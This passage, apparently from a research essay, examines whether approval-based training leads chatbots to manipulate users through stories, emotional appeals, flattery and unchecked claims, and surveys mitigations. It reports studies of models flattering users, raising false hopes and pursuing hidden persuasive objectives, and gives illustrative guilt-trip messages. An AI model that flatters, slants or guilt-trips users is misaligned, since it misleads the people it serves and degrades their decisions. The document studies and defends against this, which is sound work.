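Even so, the AI systems ranked higher on logic, with an average place of 8th compared with 14th for the students, who also filled the bottom eight places. The logic ranking is questionable, because a model lost only if it classified its own message as a concession. A model that kept rejecting good arguments could therefore outrank one that accepted them. The study covered one topic and included no significance tests, but it does show that readers' impressions are a poor guide to who wins under formal rules,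 and most preference data consists of such impressions.

### Evidence for the look of substance

These results suggest that people reward answers for appearing substantive and for agreeing with them more than for telling stories or appealing to emotion. Evaluators who were short of time accepted consistent arguments and invented statistics. Shoppers who could not check a product rewarded good news about it, and ChatGPT users apparently rewarded agreement. The models in the audit mostly argued from logic and evidence, and the persuasion reward model in the British study selected replies with slightly more claims. Rater biases towards long, structured and confident answers are consistent with this, and the warmth experiments suggest that a friendly tone can come with more agreement.

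The populist campaign statements are the main counterevidence. They suggest that the kind of writing that wins approval depends on the audience and the task, and that a model competing for votes may learn to provoke anger even if one that answers medical questions does not. The Reddit comments, which were the most upvoted replies to each post, weakly support the same conclusion because they contained more negative emotion and personal testimony than the models' replies.

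The evidence that training on approval doesn't encourage storytelling is even weaker, because none of the training experiments counted stories, and tasks such as reading tests and shopping queries give a model little opportunity to tell one. Preference training can only amplify what a model already writes, so a model that rarely tells stories may continue to avoid them even if raters would strongly favor them. The audits can't isolate the effect of that training because they did not examine the same models beforehand. The models' logical style could come from the example answers that developers wrote, or from rewards for correctness.

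A single experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take an open model that has not had preference training and teach it to answer questions in four styles, each used equally often: plain, as a story, as a warning, and with praise for the user. Answers in every style would make the same claims and have the same share of errors. The questions would include medical choices, purchases and personal conflicts.

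The researchers would then train three copies of the model at the same optimisation strength. One would learn from quick votes by the people who had asked the questions, one from votes by people who had first seen a fact-check, and one from accuracy alone. Before and after training, they would count stories, emotional appeals, confident wording, checkable claims and agreement with the user. New readers would also make decisions based on the answers. The facts would make accepting the right choice for half of these readers and the wrong choice for the rest.

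If raters mainly approve of answers that look substantive, training on quick votes should increase confident wording and the number of claims, but stories and warnings should be no more common than in the copy trained on accuracy. If stories and warnings become more common with quick votes but not with votes cast after a fact-check, raters were probably missing errors in them. If they become more common with both, people simply like them, and the readers' decisions would show whether that preference does harm.

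## When emotional or narrative framing is legitimate

A chatbot might do nothing wrong by using stories and warnings if people like them and make no worse decisions after reading them. Some philosophers would still object in certain cases, because they judge influence by how it works on a person as well as by the decision it leads to. Others argue that feelings and stories are often part of reasoning well.

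### Hidden influence and faulty states of mind

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A parent who reads that 96 in 100 treated children stay free of the infection is unlikely to notice that the chatbot could have said that 4 in 100 get it. If the chatbot chose the wording for its effect, this would probably count as manipulation under their definition. Susser and his co-authors emphasise the harm to autonomy, people's ability to make decisions that are really their own.

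But as *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out, people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulation, and these are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides an intention rather than the influence itself. That doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know what the teenager wants.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. Manipulation on this account doesn't require secrecy. A guilt trip is manipulative because it makes people feel guiltier than they should, even if they can see what is happening.

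On both accounts, influence can be wrong even if it benefits the person. Philosophers often call manipulation "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that manipulation always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. Few think harm to the target is the only thing that makes it wrong.

### The case for feelings and stories

A graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs does not seem manipulative, even if it teaches the smoker nothing new. Appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions, also often work through feeling. One way to explain these examples is to treat emotions as responses to facts, so that fear can be reasonable when a danger is real. Someone who feels nothing on hearing that their child is in danger has arguably failed to grasp the danger.

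The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this move doesn't settle the hard question of which emotional appeals are manipulative. Noggle's standard gives an answer, and it permits more appeals to emotion than the phrase "bypassing reason" suggests, including arousing fear that fits the facts.

Stories can also convey what an outcome is like, which figures leave out. A parent can learn from "10 in 100" how often children go to hospital, but not what it is like to watch a child struggle to breathe. A parent weighing an infection against an allergic reaction needs to know how bad each one is as well as how likely. But a vivid account of how bad an outcome is can also make it seem more common.

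The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is not typically bad. He counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. On his definition, a chatbot that tells a worried parent "it's clear how much you care" may be manipulating them harmlessly. The disagreement is partly about the word, since people who call something manipulation usually mean to criticise it.

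Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, add that no presentation is neutral. A surgeon has to give either a survival rate or a death rate, and one who gives both must put one first. These defenders argue that if some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately is not manipulative. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a man on a packed subway train cannot avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out the door to make the rival miss the interview.

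A chatbot has to use some frame, but that doesn't excuse a misleading one. A reasonable aim is to choose the frame that leaves the reader with the most accurate understanding. Not every framing effect bypasses reason, because a speaker's choice of words can itself carry information.

### Three messages and three tests

These arguments suggest three tests for a framing. The first, based on Noggle's account, is whether the feeling fits the facts. The second, based on the concern about hidden influence, is whether the user would accept the method if the chatbot disclosed it. The third, based on the concern about harm, is whether the framing helps the user decide better. The imaginary winter treatment includes an example of each kind of disputed framing.

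**A true and proportionate warning.** The chatbot writes: "Without treatment, 10 in 100 children go to hospital with this infection, and struggling to breathe is frightening for a child. Treatment cuts that to 4 in 100, though another 2 in 100 go to hospital with an allergic reaction." This message passes all three tests. The fear matches a real danger, and the parent has the figures needed to keep it in proportion. Few parents would mind being told that the chatbot mentioned the breathing so that they would take the risk seriously. Accepting the treatment lowers the child's total risk of a hospital stay from 10 in 100 to 6 in 100.

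**A true but unrepresentative story.** With the same facts, the chatbot describes Leo's four nights in hospital after his treatment and gives no rates. Leo is real and sympathy for him is appropriate, but his story directs all the parent's attention to the less common danger. Few parents would accept this method if the chatbot added, "I chose Leo because his case is frightening, and most treated children stay well." A parent who refuses the treatment because of Leo raises their child's risk from 6 in 100 to 10 in 100.

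Adding the rates would fix most of this, because the story would then show what the 2 in 100 go through. The parent might still give Leo too much weight and refuse. The tests would then give different results, because the chatbot would have done nothing it needed to hide, but the parent would still have decided badly.

**A guilt appeal that reverses a good decision.** Now suppose allergic reactions are common enough to bring the total risk with treatment to 16 in 100. A parent reads these figures and refuses treatment. The chatbot replies, "Could you forgive yourself if she caught it and you had done nothing?" The parent gives in, and the child's risk rises from 10 in 100 to 16 in 100.

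The reply makes no false claim, because it is a question. The parent may well notice the pressure, so a strict definition of manipulation as hidden influence might not cover it. The reply still fails all three tests, because guilt is the wrong feeling for someone who has made the right choice, few parents would accept a chatbot that tried to make them feel guilty to change their minds, and the resulting decision is worse.

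### Where the tests disagree

Suppose instead that the treatment helps, and the chatbot exaggerates the danger of the infection to persuade a parent who is about to refuse it. The parent makes a better decision, but the facts don't justify the parent's fear, and the parent would probably object on finding out. People who care only about results may approve, but their argument depends on the chatbot knowing which choice is best. As with the explanations that raised reliance on GPT-4o's predictions, an emotional appeal that works regardless of the facts improves decisions only if the chatbot is right more often than wrong. It also gives parents no way to catch the chatbot's mistakes, while an accurate explanation might help them do so.

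The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation by this kind of carelessness. In his view, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to them. This definition is easier to apply to a chatbot than ones that require a plan to mislead. A developer who trains a model on approval, without checking why people approved, could produce careless influence without anyone intending to deceive.

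Acceptance is also an unreliable test, because the influence itself may partly produce it. Many of the people who preferred flattering replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues might have accepted the flattery even if the chatbot had disclosed it.

Prior consent is a more convincing justification. A smoker might ask a chatbot to frighten them whenever they want a cigarette, even if the fear is sometimes stronger than the risk of one more cigarette warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which someone manipulates a friend to stop her from returning to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. The manipulation supports her decision, but it would still seem better to help her without it.

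### Claims that nobody can check in time

A long list of facts can fail as rational persuasion, even though it looks like the opposite of an emotional appeal. In the large British study, GPT-4.5 made about six inaccurate claims in a typical conversation when told to use information. Spending one minute checking each of its 22 or so claims would take a listener more than twice as long as the average conversation lasted.

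According to Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Claims that go by too fast to examine do not meet that condition, but they may not be manipulation either. Claudia Mills defines a manipulator as someone who knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones, which may not describe a model that starts making errors when it runs short of facts. A plain list of claims would also contain none of the eight manipulative cues that Google DeepMind counted in its experiments.

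The emotional test is little help here, since the list need not arouse any feeling. It is also hard to judge whether people decided better on political questions, because they disagree about the right answer. Disclosure is a more useful test. If a chatbot admitted, "I was told to argue one side, and about six of these claims are probably wrong," most people would be dissatisfied and want to know which claims were wrong.

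Still, it is often sensible for patients to accept many claims from doctors that they can't check. Doctors are trained and can lose their licence, and patients can usually assume that their doctor is trying to help. A large number of claims is therefore a problem mainly when the speaker is unreliable or has a hidden aim, as the models in the British study did.

### What companies and the law allow

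OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Under this passage, the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but should not treat its guess about what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

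If a parent is about to refuse a helpful treatment, this would allow an AI to remind them of the figures but not to guilt-trip them. It is less helpful in borderline cases, such as telling Leo's story along with the rates. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult choices.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model, allows Claude to appeal to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", a standard close to Noggle's. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The document also includes a version of the disclosure test, defining deception as creating false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening.

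Anthropic allows Claude to choose what to emphasize out of kindness. When someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that grief shows how much the person cared. But it should not claim nothing could have been done.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. King describes the threshold as covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. It applies to a model's capabilities, so it doesn't permit or forbid any particular message.

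Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Under guidelines the European Commission published that month, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions if it is transparent, uses accurate information and leaves people free to decide. Regulators should judge whether harm is significant by factors such as its severity, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

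None of these documents discusses the three messages, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Rule | Proportionate warning | Leo's story without rates | Guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed | Probably barred | Barred |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Does not apply to single messages | Does not apply to single messages | Does not apply to single messages |
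| Article 5 of the AI Act | Allowed | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

Under Article 5, the outcome of the last two cases could depend on how many parents are persuaded. About 4 more children would go to hospital for every 100 parents whom Leo's story persuades to refuse, and about 6 more for every 100 who give in to the guilt appeal. A chatbot that changed the minds of 10,000 parents through guilt would cause roughly 600 extra hospital stays, which is much easier to call significant than one family's increase in risk.

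Akbulut and colleagues object to relying on outcomes alone. A developer testing a model before release can observe its behavior but not the harm it will later cause, and small harms to individuals may add up across a society. They therefore treat an attempt at manipulation as harmful even if it fails. King, announcing the same research, defines harmful manipulation more narrowly, as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. The exaggerated warning that leads to a good decision would count as manipulation for Akbulut and colleagues but not under King's definition. Article 5 would probably not cover it either, while Anthropic's rules would forbid it.

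The company documents also describe how the companies intend their models to behave. In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully follow the document. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts as its own view. If a campaigner asks Claude for a persuasive leaflet about Leo, writing it is not dishonest under those rules, and whether Claude should write it depends on Anthropic's separate guidance on avoiding harm. Although the campaigner knows the leaflet is one-sided, a parent who picks it up in a waiting room may not.

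## Ways to reduce the influence of framing

Readers have little protection against one-sided framing unless someone reduces it beforehand or gives them a way to check it. Developers can change what a model is rewarded for in training and how it presents facts, and they can offer readers tools and warnings. Researchers have tested versions of all these approaches, but few of the tests involved stories or emotional appeals.

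### Removing the advantage during training

Preference training spreads traits that go with high reward, so Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting the advantage from the reward. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

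where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> over the starting model's agreeing answers and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average over its correcting ones. If training would not increase agreement anyway, the penalty is zero. Otherwise it is just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, theirs stays closest to what uncorrected training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what raters taught it.

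The same algebra works if *A* marks emotional framing. In the earlier example, emotional answers earned 0.5 more than plain ones, and training raised their share from 30% to 54%. A penalty of 0.5 would keep the share at 30% and true claims at 80.5%. The penalty helps less when raters value truth but miss errors in emotional answers. In that case, a penalty of about 0.55 would hold the emotional share at 30%, and true claims would rise from 80.5% to 86.7%, but only 70% of the emotional answers would still be true.

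Unlike agreement with a false belief, which is always a mistake, an emotional answer can be accurate and fitting. Penalising all emotional language would penalise proportionate warnings as much as guilt appeals, so developers would need a detector that judges whether the emotion fits the facts. Even detectors of agreement are noisy, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit their errors. The small model that judged framing in the JANUS benchmark also made mistakes, and training against it would favour slanted wording that it misses.

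Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement score when a reward model picked the best of several answers. How much general quality the minimal correction would preserve in practice remains untested.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward models' training data. They took pairs of answers that both lacked a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that raters had rejected. The other answer remained the preferred one, so the new data contained many pairs in which the answer with jargon was rejected. The researchers mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further on the combined data.

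After training, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the added feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. Before training, the models chose answers with lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so training them against both moved them away from human preferences. For flattery, that may not be a loss, since people's preference for it is part of the problem.

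Developers could use the same method on stories, but if they added stories only to rejected answers, the reward model would learn to give accurate stories lower scores too. Adding stories equally often to preferred answers should train it not to treat a story as a sign of good or bad quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models, on single questions in English, and did not use the improved models to train a chatbot.

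Both methods require developers to name the unwanted trait in advance. Liang and colleagues avoid this by collecting feedback later. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant, decides what to buy, and rates the conversation only after learning whether the product has the required feature. The assistant's text does not affect the simulated facts about the product, so raising false hopes no longer leads to a better rating.

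Researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, then tested both with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
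| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants would have scored almost the same on a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat, although one of them left the average shopper worse off than if they had bought nothing. The hindsight version's benefit also carried over to other tasks. On a test of invented facts, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback.

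The shoppers had a single clear requirement and read prepared answers. Medical advice is harder to judge in hindsight. A parent whose child has an allergic reaction may give correct advice a low rating, but one child's outcome, like Maya's healthy winter, is weak evidence about the treatment. Raters would need to see what happened to many similar children.

The simulated users are another weak point. Chun and Elkins found that emotional passages had almost no effect on language models' decisions, so a simulated parent might ignore a guilt appeal that would sway a real parent. Hindsight feedback would then fail to penalise the appeal.

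### Presenting the facts differently

Health communication researchers have tested many ways of presenting a risk in written health materials and patient decision aids. Their trials did not include AI answers, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

The best-supported advice is to give absolute numbers. "Treatment cuts infections by 60%" is true of the imaginary winter treatment, but it would also be true if infections fell from 10 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives a real example: the same benefit of breast cancer screening can be described as "reduces the risk of dying" by 25% or as preventing one death per 1,000 women. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* reports that people think a treatment works better, and are more likely to accept it, when they see the relative reduction,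 but judge its effect more accurately when they see the rates with and without treatment.

*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) found strong support for using the same denominator throughout, and for pictures that show the affected people as part of the whole group. It advises against words such as "rare" and against the "1 in X" format, which makes a risk seem larger than the same risk expressed per 100. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten trials, found that people overestimated the risk of side effects when they read words instead of numbers. A chatbot could easily follow all of this advice.

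Giving both frames of a risk, such as survival and mortality, is commonly advised but has weaker support. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. Adding survival figures therefore changed decisions, but the result was not obviously neutral. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* recommends stating the number of deaths and converting it once into the number of survivors.

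Readers do not always welcome the repetition. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that none of its focus groups had a majority who preferred the combined version. *Evidence-based patient choice* reports that some readers of a prostate cancer booklet felt talked down to when it explained that 45 men in 100 having a side effect meant that 55 did not. The booklet's writers kept both figures but varied the wording.

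Requiring adverse facts alongside favourable ones would have changed little in JANUS, because the models rarely left the adverse facts out. It also would not cancel the influence of a story. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 466 findings from 161 articles and found moderate evidence that anecdotes about a side effect make it seem more likely, even when the numbers are also given. The effect grows with the share of anecdotes that describe bad outcomes. For a reaction that affects 2 in 100 children, a representative set of stories would need 49 children without a reaction for each child like Leo, which is too many for a chatbot's answer.

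The evidence on stating uncertainty is thin. Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons between a single figure and a range or similar display, with inconsistent effects on how likely people thought the event was. Verbal reminders that nobody can predict an individual's future made no difference. Developers still have a reason to state uncertainty, because the reader deserves to know about it, but they can't count on doing so to counteract a slanted answer.

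The closest test of an output rule with AI is the accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. The instruction restricts false claims but not framing.

### Verification tools and labels

Liao and Sundar added verification options to their experiment with a chatbot that gave false health information. McVerry describes four versions: a small icon warning of possible errors, a button that people had to click to check the answer, an optional button, and no verification option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of the people given the optional button clicked it.

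People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so the difference between those who clicked the button and those who didn't could partly reflect that existing doubt. And because every answer was false, a button that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them tell true from false.

Labeling text as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read GPT-4o's arguments for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Participants who were told that an expert AI model wrote the text changed their views about as much as those who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no clear effect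 on how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it, although 94.6% of them believed the label.

Other experiments have found that an AI label makes arguments less persuasive than a human one does. In one described by Noels and colleagues, the effect was stronger when the supposed human was an expert. Gallegos and colleagues called the AI an "expert", which may have hidden this effect in their study. Their messages also relied on evidence, and they expect a larger effect for text that sounds more personal. Chatbot users, though, already know they are talking to an AI, so the label adds nothing, and they still don't know whether the AI has a hidden aim.

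### Warnings about persuasion

Warning people about AI persuasion can reduce its effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that language models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. A chatbot then argued against most participants' political views. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

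The first experiment randomly assigned the chatbot to use facts or emotional appeals, and the second covered 15 issues. The effect of the warning did not clearly vary between facts and emotional appeals or across issues. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect. Their trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points, which could be due to chance.

These experiments tested only chatbots that were trying to persuade, so they don't show how the warning affects honest advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a bias warning made an accurate correction less effective, so putting a warning on every answer could protect people from slanted answers but also make them ignore good ones.

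More specific warnings have had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For about half of them, the interface began labelling manipulative replies after three turns. It highlighted the manipulative wording, named the tactic, such as flattery, and explained the hidden incentive it served. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's objective with the labels and 15.3 points without them, a reduction of 78%.

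The control group saw no warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the detailed labels add to a simple notice. People who saw the labels also rated the chatbot as less capable and were less willing to act on its advice. After the researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone, both groups trusted AI assistants less, but belief that these assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further in the group that saw the labels. That loss of trust would be harmful if the labels appeared on an honest chatbot by mistake.

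Labels of a chatbot's tactics would probably contain mistakes outside a laboratory. The laboratory labels were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan, which listed its tactic before each reply. Whoever deploys a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to share that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them.

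Training people beforehand avoids the need for a detector. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes "inoculation", which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation and advance warnings increased resistance to persuasion by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. In one field experiment, researchers placed 90-second videos about techniques such as emotional language and scapegoating before YouTube videos, reaching about 5.4 million users. Those studies did not test conversations with chatbots, which can change tactics when a person resists.

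### Would people ignore plainer advice?

The main objection to these remedies is that accurate advice without stories or emotion would be harder to understand and easier to ignore. The evidence is stronger for its being easier to ignore. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* summarises older reviews in which people were 1.22 times as likely to adopt a healthy behaviour when the message stressed its benefits, and the odds of going for screening were 1.18 times as high when the message stressed the drawbacks of not going. Ancker and colleagues also list anecdotes and framing among only three presentation methods with moderate to strong evidence of changing health intentions or behaviour. However, most of that evidence concerns intentions, and they found too little evidence to say whether framing changes behaviour.

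The benefit of greater compliance depends on the advice. Suppose 50 in 100 people follow plain advice and 61 follow a version that stresses the benefits. If the advice is right 95% of the time, about 10 of the 11 additional people gain and one loses. If it is right 70% of the time, about 8 gain and 3 lose. The objection is therefore strong for a health service promoting a well-tested vaccine and weaker for a chatbot answering an unusual question. It hardly applies where the right choice depends on the patient's values. In the same older reviews, patients were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures, but that doesn't mean more of them chose well.

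There is less evidence that plain presentation harms understanding. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports a trial with 91 people in which positive and negative wording made no difference to comprehension or willingness to use the treatment. In the COVID-19 study, people liked the survival figures better but may have understood them less well. But including numbers does help, according to IPDAS, an international collaboration on standards for patient decision aids. It reports that people were 1.7 times as likely to understand their risks accurately when an aid included probabilities.

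Some favourable framing may also be harmless. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reviews attempts to prevent side effects that people get because they expect them. In the only study it found that measured perceived risk, people overestimated the risk under both frames, but by less when the wording stressed how many people avoid the side effect.

A better argument for stories is that they are easier to remember. Graeber and colleagues found that a statistic's effect on beliefs faded much faster within a day than a story's, so a parent who decides next week may remember Maya and forget the figures. But the parent can reopen a chatbot's written answer and check the figures before deciding.
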